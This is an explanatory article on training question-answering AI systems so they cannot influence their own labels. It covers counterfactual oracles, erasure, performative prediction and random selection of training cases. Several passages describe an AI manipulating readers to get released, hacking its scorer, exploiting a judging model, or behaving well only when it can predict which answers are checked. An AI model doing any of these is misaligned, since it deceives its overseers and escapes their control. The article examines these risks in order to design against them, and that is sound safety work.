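# Training labels that a question-answering AI cannot influence

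## How can a question-answering system influence the labels it is scored against?

In machine learning, a label is the recorded correct answer to a training question. Developers train a question-answering system by adjusting it so that its answers come closer to the labels. Usually the system's answer doesn't affect the label. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a cat is still "cat" even if the system answers "dog". But some labels can be influenced by the system's answers. If a system forecasts a company's profit, investors act on the forecast, and the developers later take the label from the company's accounts, then the forecast has helped to produce the label it is scored against.

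If a system can influence the labels it is trained on, it can become more accurate either by predicting better or by giving answers that push the outcome towards what it answered. *Label independence*, the condition that the system's answer has no causal effect on the label used to score it, removes the reward for pushing the outcome.

Much of the thinking about this problem comes from work on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. Some AI safety researchers proposed oracles as a cautious way to use a very capable AI, since an oracle cannot act on the world directly. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, because people read them and act in response.

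### From question to training update

A system that forecasts company profits might be given a description of a company's industry, past sales and debts as its question. If it answers 5 (in millions of dollars) and the label is 6, a formula called the loss function converts the difference into a single number, commonly by squaring it, which here gives (5 − 6)² = 1. The training program then adjusts each of the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, in the direction that would reduce the loss on that question, and moves on to the next one.

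*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard notation, in which the training set consists of pairs (x, y) of questions and labels. A model with parameters θ computes an estimate ŷ from each x, and training looks for the θ with the lowest total loss. A score measures the same quantity in the opposite direction, so a low loss means a good score.

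Van Duijn and colleagues describe the labels as "given beforehand", and often they are. If the label is a company's profit for 2019, the accounts closed years ago and no answer can change them. But if the question is about next year's profit, the answer can influence the label. Suppose the system answers in January and its owners publish the answer. The company then trades for a year in a market where the forecast is public, and the following January the developers add the reported profit to the training set. The loss formula and the parameter update are the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the training code could not tell whether the forecast had helped to create the profit it was scored against.

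*Offline training* uses a fixed set of questions and labels collected beforehand. *Online learning from outcomes* continues training the system on what happened after it gave its answers. The usual theory covers only the offline case. As Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), prevailing approaches to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) assume that questions and labels come from a fixed source that predictions do not affect.

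### A company whose profit depends on the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke supply an example simple enough to work through by hand. They invented 26 companies, whose profits range from 25 down to 0 if nobody sees a forecast. Call a company's unforecast profit F. If someone publishes a forecast, the profit becomes

0.7 × F + 0.6 × forecast.

For the company with F = 6, an unpublished forecast of 6 would be exactly right. Publishing that forecast produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong by 1.8. The published forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

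So the best answer depends on which profit the developers put on file. If the label is the profit the company makes when nobody has seen a forecast, the system gets its best score by answering 6. If the label is the profit after publication, it gets its best score by answering 10.5. The system knows exactly as much about the company in both cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke stipulated the formula, and an effect this large would be remarkable for a real forecaster, but a smaller coefficient than 0.6 would change only the size of the gap. (They built the example to test an oracle that learns only from *erasure events*, randomly chosen occasions on which nobody sees the answer.)

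### The path from answer to score

A *control incentive* exists when a system would score better by changing something in the world, in this case the label. A causal influence diagram shows whether one can exist. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, with one point marked as the system's decision and another as its score.

In the drawing for the published forecast, one arrow runs from the question to the answer, and another runs from the answer to the company's profit, through the investors who read the answer. The profit is the label, and an arrow runs from it to the score. Another arrow runs directly from the answer to the score, because scoring compares the answer with the label. This direct arrow is harmless, and accuracy could not be rewarded without it. The problem is the longer path, answer → label → score.

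*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a control incentive. The definition amounts to comparing two expected scores. In the first, the system's best possible answer is scored against the label that results from it. In the second, the same answer is scored against the label that would have resulted from some other answer. There is a control incentive on the label if the two expected scores differ for every best way of answering.

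In the company example, the best published answer is 10.5, which has zero loss. If the system had answered 6, the profit would have been 7.8. Scoring 10.5 against 7.8 gives a loss of 2.7² = 7.29, so there is a control incentive. If the profit is instead 6 and was already on file, the best answer is 6. The filed profit would still have been 6 under any other answer, so the loss stays at zero and there is no control incentive.

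Drawing the diagram saves doing this calculation for each case. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) proves that a diagram with a single decision admits an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the score. If no path leads from the answer to the label, a different answer would leave the label unchanged, so it could not change the score through the label. If the full path exists, some set of numerical relationships along it produces an incentive, but the path alone does not guarantee one.

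Label independence removes the arrow from answer to label. The result holds however capable the system is, which is much of its appeal for safety. But it depends on the diagram being correct, which Everitt and colleagues list as a limit of the method, along with its inability to show how strong an incentive is. The most obvious way for the guarantee to fail is for the diagram to omit a real causal influence. The answer can also still affect the world under label independence. If the system learned from old accounts and its owners publish a forecast of 6, the profit still rises to 7.8, but that figure isn't used in any score.

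A system can have a control incentive without wanting anything. The incentive comes from how the score depends on the answer, so a forecaster with one adjustable parameter can face the same incentive as a very sophisticated one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, whether or not the learner comes to pursue it. Intention requires more than an incentive. Under the formal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Cutting the path through the label therefore also rules out intentional influence on the label, at least in that technical sense and for that score.

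### Forecasts that come true, or fail, because people read them

A prediction is *performative* when releasing it changes the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast with enough authority would invalidate itself by causing economic activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction* and give two modern examples. A prediction can be *self-fulfilling*, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also be *self-defeating*, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and so many drivers switch to it that the traffic becomes heavy.

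People's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong or make it come true. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) imagine asking a question-answering system for a share price one week ahead. Traders who hear the answer will act on it, which may make an otherwise correct answer wrong. If a respected system instead predicts that a company will be bankrupt within the week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy.

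Logically, Morgenstern was too pessimistic. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, within fixed bounds, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, as 10.5 is for the company above. A fixed point can still be bad to publish, like the forecast of bankruptcy.

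*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives formulas for both effects on yes-or-no events. Let p be the probability of the event if nobody forecasts it, and q the published probability. In the self-fulfilling case, the true probability moves towards the forecast, to αq + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. In the self-defeating case, a forecast close to 0 or 1 moves the true probability towards one half. Under the paper's formula, if a candidate has a 95% chance of winning and a forecaster publishes that figure, the chance falls to about 59% because supporters stay at home.

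The drift formula also shows how scoring on influenced outcomes can reward a false answer. Let p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, and suppose the forecast is scored by squared error, with the event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. An honest forecast of 0.3 leaves the probability at 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.21. A forecast of 0 lowers the probability to 0.15, for an expected loss of 0.15. The forecast of 0 is wrong, since the event still happens about one time in seven, but it scores better because it made the outcome more predictable.

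Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second source of accuracy *steering*, to separate it from *learning*, which means fitting the world as it currently is. They write the loss after release as the loss on current data plus the change in loss that the release causes. Suppose the company's last published forecast was 6, so the profit in the current data is 7.8. Judged by learning alone, an answer of 10.5 is poor, with a loss of 7.29 on those data. Publishing it moves the profit to 10.5, so steering reduces the loss to zero.

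Influence on outcomes is sometimes welcome. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen. Scoring the warnings by whether a crash followed would count every success as an error, and training on that score would discourage the warnings. Because the system is meant to influence outcomes, the label needs changing.

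### Three routes from answer to label

An answer can influence the training labels in three ways, each with a different remedy. It can change the outcome, change which outcomes people record, or change what the labeller writes down.

In lending, a prediction can change the outcome. When a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use this example in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* and add that the feedback loop closes only if the outcome goes back into the data for training or checking the model. If the bank never retrained its model, it would still be harming borrowers, but the model would not be rewarded for predicting the defaults the bank caused.

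A system's answers can change which outcomes are recorded. Suppose a company uses a model to predict how well applicants would do a job, and hires those with high predictions. It later learns how well those people performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Pagan and colleagues compare the model's answer to a gate. Rejecting an applicant does not change their ability, so no individual label has changed, but the model's earlier answers determine which labels are collected. This can create an incentive to influence which cases are recorded. Krueger and colleagues observe that a content recommender scored on predicting clicks would score better if it drove away users whose clicks are hard to predict. For a whole training set to be independent of the system's answers, the decision to record each case must also be independent of them.

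The remaining way for a system to influence its labels is through the labeller. For example, a clerk might sort customer complaints into categories with a model's suggestion already on the screen. A customer writes that a parcel came late and damaged. Without the suggestion, the clerk might have filed this under "damage", but the model suggests "late delivery", which is defensible, and the clerk accepts it. The parcel and the complaint are unchanged, but the label now agrees with the model. When that label is used in the next round of training, the model scores well because it swayed the clerk. A model can also change the labeller's standards gradually, over many cases. Krueger and colleagues warn that wherever training uses human feedback, one way to improve performance is to change people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. In the clerk's case, the influence is easy to prevent,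 because the clerk could choose a category before the suggestion appears.

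## How does hiding some answers remove the reward for influencing the outcome?

The label for a forecast of next year's profit is harder to protect than the clerk's label, because people want to read the forecast now and the profit won't be known for a year. Hiding every forecast until the accounts are published would keep the labels independent, but nobody could use the forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed hiding a few randomly chosen answers and scoring only those. They called the design a *counterfactual oracle* because its best answer describes what would happen if nobody read it.

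### One episode, step by step

An episode covers a single question, from the asking to the reward. It runs like this:

1. A user asks about some quantity F that a computer will later be able to look up, such as a company's profit. The system produces an answer o, which goes into storage unread.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The developers set the probability of erasure low, say at one in ten.
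3. If the draw calls for erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. A scoring program waits for the outcome, takes its value from a source that the developers chose in advance, and rewards the system according to how close o came.
4. If the draw does not call for erasure, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. The episode is over, and only then do people read the answer.

The system has to answer before the draw decides whether people will read its answer or the answer will be erased. If it knew that people would read the answer, it would earn zero whatever it answered, so the reward would give it no reason to prefer an accurate answer to a random one. Because it can't tell which way the draw will go, its best policy is to answer every question as if the answer were certain to be erased.

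Hiding some answers ensures that the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the outcome. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues show where the procedure breaks the path answer → label → score, which must be intact for the system to have a control incentive on the label. When people read the answer, it can influence the label, but the reward is zero regardless, so the label doesn't affect the score. When the draw erases the answer, the label does affect the score, but the answer can't influence the label because nobody reads it.

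### Why the best answer ignores its own effects

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o).

E stands for erasure, and I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is negative squared error, S = −(F − o)². The property holds only if o has no effect on F, which erasure ensures.

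The best answer follows in a few lines. Unerased episodes contribute nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of erasure times the average score in erased episodes. Let m be the expected value of F given erasure, written E(F | E), and let v be the variance of F in the same episodes. The average score is then

−v − (m − o)².

Nobody reads the answer o in an erased episode, so o does not affect m or v. It changes only the term (m − o)², which is zero when o = m. So the best answer is m = E(F | E), which does not depend on o.

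Suppose a company is equally likely to make 4 or 8 if nobody sees a forecast. Then the mean m is 6 and the variance v is 4. An answer of 6 scores −4 on average, and an answer of 7 scores −5. If answers are erased one time in ten, the expected rewards are −0.4 and −0.5. Making erasure rarer brings the two rewards closer together, but 6 is still the best answer.

The derivation also requires that the probability of erasure not depend on the answer. Under squared error, a perfect forecast scores zero, which is also the reward for an unerased episode, and any other forecast scores less. A system that could influence whether its answer is erased would therefore do best by avoiding erasure.

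Scoring an oracle on what happens after its answer is published can leave several answers that would each prove correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would in each case make that figure correct. Picking one means making a decision about the founder's future, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could bend the choice towards outcomes it favours. The counterfactual oracle doesn't have this choice, because its correct answer, E(F | E), is a single number.

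The scoring rule matters more when the system also chooses what to forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking for the most likely value of some variable and its probability, for example which of several companies will make the largest profit and how likely that is. The system names a company and a probability o, and F is 1 if that company comes top and 0 if it doesn't. Minus squared error would be a bad rule here because the system could get a perfect score by naming a company that is certain not to come top and giving it a probability of 0.

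Their general formula avoids this. For any strictly convex function g with slope g′, the rule

S = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

is proper. With g(o) = o² it becomes 2Fo − o², which differs from minus squared error only by the term F². When the question is fixed, the system has no influence over F² and the two rules favour the same answer. When the system picks the company, they come apart. If the named company has probability p of coming top, the best o is p and the expected score is p². A company with a 60% chance is worth 0.36 and a certain loser is worth nothing, so the system does best by naming the likeliest winner. The general condition is that g must be increasing as well as convex.

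### An answer that would get the system released

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the oracle for a pessimistic case. They assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement. Once released, it would collect the maximum reward, so that answer is the best one for an ordinary oracle.

Under the erasure procedure, the same answer gets no reward for being persuasive. If the draw erases it, nobody reads it or releases the system. The scoring program still compares it with the company's profit, and it is presumably far off. If the draw leaves it in place, people may read it and act on it, but the system's reward was already fixed at zero. An honest forecast gets a higher reward in erased episodes and the same reward in the rest.

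Hiding some answers changes what the reward favours, but it does not filter out dangerous answers. If the system produced a dangerous message for some other reason, people would still read it nine times out of ten. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion from 2019, one participant feared that a system might produce such a message by chance early in training, when its answers are close to random. Another replied that the probability would be infinitesimal without any pressure towards such messages. The reply is convincing for a system that outputs a profit figure, since hardly any number could be used to manipulate a reader. For a system that writes long texts, whether the reply holds depends on how rare dangerous texts are.

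Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the AI to a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. But people always read its answer before the outcome that determines its reward, so the answer can still influence that outcome and, through it, the label. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking it only questions where publishing an answer would not change which answer on the list is best.

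### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on the 26 invented companies by training a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a list of 26 digits, all 0 except for a 1 marking the company, and its output was a forecast of that company's profit. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which each company made F, its profit when no one reads a forecast.

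They then plotted the network's mean squared error as the number of erased episodes grew. It fell to zero when measured against profits in erased episodes, but not when measured against profits after publication.

The remaining error can be calculated from the formula for profit after publication, 0.7 × F + 0.6 × forecast. A fully trained network answers F, and publishing F produces a profit of 1.3F, so the forecast is too low by 0.3F. The company with F = 25 makes 32.5, for a squared error of 56.25, while the company with F = 0 makes nothing, as forecast. The mean squared error over all 26 companies is about 19.1, so a typical miss is about 4.4. Further training cannot reduce this error, because the network already gives the right answer to the question it was trained on.

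The experiment is weak evidence that the design is safe. The network only had to memorise 26 numbers, and it could not have manipulated anyone, whatever its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke also did not train a second network on published profits for comparison. The experiment does illustrate which quantity the design learns, but the claim that a much more capable system would gain nothing by influencing the outcome rests on the derivation.

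The remaining error is also the basis of an objection to the whole approach. The counterfactual answer predicts what happens if nobody reads it, but the person who asked does read it, so in Heitzig's words the answer "describes the wrong world". For example, an investor who asks what the largest company will earn is told 25, but the company earns 32.5.

How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can act on to stop the predicted harm. If a city asks how many people will die in next summer's heatwave, the useful figure is the number of deaths if nobody acts on the forecast, and publishing that figure should make it wrong because people will act to prevent some of the deaths. An investor has less use for a forecast that leaves out the effect of its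 own publication, unless that effect is small or can be estimated separately.

Heitzig would leave the oracle's influence in place but remove its choice among the answers that come true. The oracle would report a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule. Under certain conditions on how readers react, this set is the interval from the outcome with no answer to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the company with F = 6, the interval would run from 6 to 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle reports only 6.

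### What erasure requires

Erasure can also be seen as a way to produce labels, because each erased episode adds one question and one outcome that the answer had no chance to influence. Erasure therefore in effect selects training cases at random. The quality of the labels depends on the arrangements around them, three of which are hard to carry out.

Hiding answers works only if people can measure the outcome without seeing the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors try the treatment only when the oracle recommends it, then an episode with an erased answer has no outcome, and the scoring program has nothing to compare the answer with. The answers that people do read are informative only if someone tests the treatment in the episodes where the answer is erased.

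Users may therefore have to commit in advance to doing something when an answer is erased. *Contest*, the 2019 announcement in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives an example. A funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. The funder promises that if the answer is erased, it will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and then compare their results. It then asks the oracle to predict which team would most consistently outperform the others. Such promises cost money, and the funder has to keep them whenever the draw calls for erasure.

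E(F | E) is the expected profit in episodes where the forecast was erased, so it also includes the effects of people's reactions to the erasure. If a company's managers postpone their decisions until they have a forecast, the label is the profit with those decisions postponed. If they ask another oracle, the label may depend on that oracle's answer.

A human examiner would have to read the answer, which would bring back the influence that erasure removed. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, suggested keeping the answer isolated until the label exists and then having a program compute a simple distance between the two. Dai at first held that the system could not cheat such a scorer. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so its output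 is not strictly independent of what the oracle does, and that making it hard to hack runs into the same difficulties as confining a dangerous system. Dai later gave up the original claim but still suspected that the precautions make the risk a lot smaller.

A scorer that only subtracts one number from another gives the oracle very little to exploit, but some useful questions need a more complicated scorer. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking an oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum, with a machine learning model judging how similar the predicted posts were to the real ones. The entrant conceded that the oracle might produce text that exploits weaknesses in the judging model, in which case a simpler measure of similarity would have to be used.

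The argument about release assumes that a system gains nothing from events after its episode ends. If its reward also counted later episodes, it could benefit from writing a persuasive message. It would get zero reward for the current episode, but people might read the message and release the system, which could then arrange excellent scores for itself in later episodes. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that a nearly identical version of itself will soon face a similar question, so if it also aimed at the success of later versions, it would still have a reason to escape. The contest rules accordingly required that an oracle receive its reward by the end of the episode and face no further questions before then. Developers can define the reward this way, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce a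 system that aims only at the current episode.

The zero reward in unerased episodes is harmless in theory, because a constant cannot favour one answer over another, but it can cause problems in practice. Under squared error, zero is a perfect score. A training program that treats these zeros as ordinary feedback will therefore receive apparently perfect scores for answers of every quality, and the rare informative scores may get lost among them. Participants in the 2019 discussion agreed that skipping the update in unerased episodes would solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own network worked this way and learned nothing from the episodes in which people saw its forecasts.

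### Erasure that happens only in a model

Actually erasing answers withholds them from the people who asked. Several designs avoid this by having the system reason about an erasure that never happens.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a *twin network*, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the system's answer in only one copy. The score depends only on the other, so the system gains nothing by changing the world where people read its answer. The diagram doesn't specify whether the outcome in the unread copy comes from occasionally erasing a real answer before anyone reads it, or from a model.

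Armstrong has described a version that relies on the system having a causal model of its surroundings. With such a model, the system does not need a signal that its answer has been erased. It can compute which answer would best fit the outcome if nobody read the answer, and give that answer every time.

Holtman worked out a similar design in more detail. The system runs in a *learning world*, which is the real one, and builds a model from its record of what happens there. The designers then alter the model to make a *planning world*, in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the system answers. The system looks for the answer that best predicts the outcome in the planning world and displays it on the real screen, so users still see every answer.

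The model must predict what follows a blank screen, which is hard because the screen was never blank in the real record. For the company with F = 6, if the system has always published a forecast of 6, the record shows a profit of 7.8 every year. A model that ignores the forecast's effect would then predict 7.8 as the profit without a forecast. To predict 6, the model has to work out how much of the profit came from the forecast. Nothing in the record would correct a wrong estimate, whereas a system with real erasures would eventually record a profit of 6.

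Holtman suggests two ways for the model to learn what happens when the screen is blank. One is to actually erase some answers, as exploratory actions. The other is to use occasions on which people read the answer to a different question. If the oracle spent last year forecasting rainfall, people saw no profit forecast from it, so last year's profits can show the model what happens when a profit forecast is erased. This works only if the rainfall forecast carried no information about profits, which is doubtful for, say, a farming company.

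The same idea can apply to systems other than oracles. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes some parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and deliberate action can easily do harm through them. Its method trains a system only on the effects of its actions that bypass the delicate part. The calculation gives the delicate part the values it would have had under some default action, and lets everything else respond to what the system actually does. For an oracle, the delicate part would be the readers' reactions and the default action would be a blank answer, which makes the method the same as imagined erasure.

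Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting objective contains no control incentive over the delicate part. But the calculation needs a causal model, and they show that experiments cannot in general identify the required effects beyond a single time step. One forecast with one outcome may be simple enough, but for a long series of answers to the same readers, the designers would have to rely on assumptions about how the readers respond. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects, so Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that the delicate part should be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm.

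The user can also put the assumption in the question, by asking how likely an event is if the answer is deleted or has no effect on the world. Heitzig mentions recent proposals of this kind for "Scientist AI", systems meant to predict and never to act. The assumption may distort the forecast if the system draws conclusions from everything in its question. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor. A model told to assume that they did may infer that something strange is going on, and its forecast will then describe a strange world. If answers really are erased at random, the model has an ordinary explanation for why nobody read this one.

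Hubinger and colleagues see a more serious difficulty in other AI systems. Even if nobody in the imagined world reads this model's answer, other predictors in that world may expect people to read it and try to predict what it says. The answer the model would have given can then still affect the outcome through those predictors. They conclude that the model would have to predict from worlds that contain no powerful AI systems. For a profit forecast, the economy in such a world would differ from the real one by much more than one missing forecast.

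## How closely does ordinary supervised training match the counterfactual oracle?

Training on old labels gives developers part of the counterfactual oracle's protection without hiding any answers, because the labels are already fixed. But the counterfactual oracle also keeps learning from a random sample of the questions people are asking now. A system trained offline does not, so it may be badly out of date even if it has no incentive to influence its labels.

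### The oracle in machine-learning terms

Armstrong and O'Rourke described their oracle as an agent that collects rewards. Wei Dai restated the design in the vocabulary of machine learning, and the title of Dai's post gives the result: *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Dai lists three characteristics:

- **Supervised training with independent labels.** The answer stays hidden until the label exists, but the labeller may look at the question.
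- **Online learning.** The oracle never stops training, so it can eventually adjust when the world changes. Dai warns that a system built with current methods might perform very badly, perhaps harmfully, while it is still adjusting.
- **Random selection of training episodes.** "Erasure" just means that the draw has picked the current episode for training.

Ordinary supervised training has independent labels but lacks continued learning and random selection. In use, the two kinds of system can still behave alike. Everitt and colleagues note that a deployed supervised system keeps acting as if its answer did not affect the outcome, whether or not it does. An offline forecaster therefore answers 6 for the company with F = 6, just as the oracle would. (Whether training on independent labels also produces a system with no wish to influence anything is a separate dispute.)

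Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke overstated the safety of their designs. For example, an oracle might give answers that serve an unfriendly government because it predicts that the government will one day control its training labels. Label independence would not prevent this, because the government could set the labels without reading any answers.

### Christiano's random checks

Dai took the idea of random selection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed it as a way for people to supervise automated systems. Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop* describes a hypothetical system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that lands heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. It consults a person only if the coin lands heads, and that person may reply long after the decision. Either way, the system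 acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin landed heads. A system that needed feedback a million times a day would consult someone about ten times a day.

Heads in Christiano's scheme plays the same role as erasure in the counterfactual oracle, and the system cannot predict the draw in either case. But the draw selects cases for a person to examine in Christiano's scheme, whereas in Armstrong and O'Rourke's it selects cases for everyone to ignore.

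In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano connects the scheme to ordinary practice, in which developers collect and label data, train a system and then deploy it. This can go wrong if conditions change and the data become less relevant, or if the data contain spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training set but not elsewhere. Christiano proposes to keep labelling a random subset of the cases that the deployed system handles, and to keep training on them. Any case may be selected for training, and the selection happens only after the system has answered.

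Christiano expected less demanding fixes to be good enough in most applications. The strict version was meant to check that a nearly perfect solution exists with reasonable overhead. If it does, shifts in the data and spurious correlations are unlikely to rule out supervised learning as a way to control very powerful systems.

Random selection doesn't make labels independent of the system's decisions, though. Christiano describes an evaluator who rates a random sample of those decisions, and an evaluator who reads a decision before rating it can be swayed by it. Dai's rule is that the answer stays hidden until the label exists. A training process can follow this rule without random selection, and vice versa.

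### Four training regimes compared

The table compares four ways to train a question-answering system. Deployment cases are the questions that people ask once the system is in use.

| Training regime | When does the label appear? | Who has seen the answer by then? | Do training cases resemble deployment cases? | What is guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, on old labels | Before training starts | Nobody, since there is no answer yet | Only if the world and the questions have stayed the same | The answer cannot affect its label |
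| Online, on erased cases | After the answer | Nobody; a program stores it for scoring | Yes, they are a random sample of current cases | The answer cannot affect its label, and training cases match current deployment cases |
| Online, on outcomes of published answers | After people have reacted to the answer | Anyone who reads the publication | Yes, they are the same cases | Training cases match deployment cases, but the answer can affect its label |
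| On ratings of the answers | After a rater has read the answer | The rater | Only if developers sample the rated cases from deployment | Answers that raters like score well, whether or not they are true |

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict example of offline training, in which a language model was trained to forecast news events on 5,120 yes-or-no questions dated between July 2024 and January 2025. A second language model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the outcomes. Every question and outcome was recorded before training began, so no forecast made in training could affect a label. On 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the mean squared error from 0.247 to 0.179. A model can therefore gain useful forecasting skill by training only on labels it had no chance to influence. Turtel and colleagues did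 not test what happens when a deployed model's forecasts feed back into its training.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *FutureWorld*, a training environment that comes closer to training on erased cases. Every evening a language model forecasts a batch of events due the next day, and the program stores the forecasts. The following evening the program looks up the outcomes and uses them to update the model. Nobody has to read a forecast before its outcome is known.

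Han and colleagues' training differs from the counterfactual oracle in where the questions come from. They generate questions from 72 websites and balance them by subject. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given day. These questions are not a random sample of what users ask, so good scores on them don't guarantee a good answer to a question about next year's profits. The model must also search the web before it answers. Its search queries reach the outside world before the outcome occurs, so strict label independence would require that the queries, like its answers, have no effect on the outcome, which is a safe assumption for the weather in Dallas.

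Training on the outcomes of published answers uses the same cases as deployment, so the two match, but scoring the answers is a problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that the usual proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts once forecasts affect outcomes. In some cases no correct forecast exists, because every forecast changes the outcome to something other than what it predicted.

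### A company whose profit drifts from 6 to 8

Suppose the market grows for the company that earned 6 when nobody saw a forecast, and its profit without a published forecast rises to 8. The description the system receives stays the same. A model trained on the old accounts will keep answering 6 until someone retrains it, although its labels were independent and its training loss may have been zero. A model that trains on erased cases starts to receive labels of 8, so 8 becomes the answer with the lowest loss on those labels.

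A model trained on the outcomes of published forecasts would also learn about the growth, but mixed with the effect of its own answers. With F = 8, the published forecast that comes true is 14, since 5.6 + 8.4 = 14. The best-scoring answers under the three regimes are therefore 6, 8 and 14, and only 8 is the company's current profit without a forecast.

The model with erased cases needs time to catch up. If each erased case moves its answer a tenth of the way towards the label, it answers about 7 after seven erased cases and 7.8 after 22. If erasure happens one time in ten, 22 erased cases take about 220 questions, and people read outdated answers to most of them. Predicting annual profits adds another delay, because each label arrives a year after the answer.

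A model trained offline can sometimes predict a change. If the old accounts show profits of 4, 5 and 6 in successive years, and the question gives the year, the model may continue the trend. In some subjects, the correct answers do not change. Everitt and colleagues mention theorem proving, where a program can check each proposed proof, and a proof that was valid ten years ago is still valid.

Language changes more than mathematics does. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small language model on each year's text from three large web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They tested each model on text from other years and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year. The gap grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It was also larger when models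 were tested on text from later years than on text from earlier years, and deployed models always face later text.

Retraining on recent labels would reduce the mismatch. But once a system is in use, the most recent labels are also the ones its answers are most likely to have influenced. Erased cases are valuable because their labels are recent and the system's answers could not have influenced them.

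### What unpredictable random selection guarantees

Let x be the question, o the system's answer and F₀ the outcome that would follow if nobody read the answer. If the draw is independent of all three, their joint distribution is the same in the cases it selects and in the cases it leaves alone:

P(x, o, F₀ | selected) = P(x, o, F₀ | not selected).

The expected value of the squared error, (F₀ − o)², is then also the same in both groups. Developers can measure the error only in the selected cases, because in the other cases people read the answer, so F₀ never happens. The selected cases work like the control group in a drug trial, which shows how the treated patients would have done without the drug.

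The guarantee also covers behaviour, because a system that cannot foresee the draw cannot give careful answers in training and careless ones in deployment. This holds on average, for cases from the same period, as long as the draw is unpredictable. Christiano puts it more strongly, saying that a learner that behaves well on the training data "really must behave well on test data". If the developers erased every tenth answer in a fixed order, a system that kept count could be accurate on every tenth question and say anything on the other nine without lowering its score. The question can also reveal the draw. If developers erase answers only when nobody urgently needs them, an urgent question is a sign that people will read the answer. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator, and a simple one is probably enough for most present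 systems.

An average can hide rare failures. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, and the system answers 10,000 questions, with one answer in ten erased. The 1,000 erased answers have about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, while the 9,000 published answers have about a 59% chance of containing at least one. The training cases match the deployment cases but are probably too few to reveal the problem.

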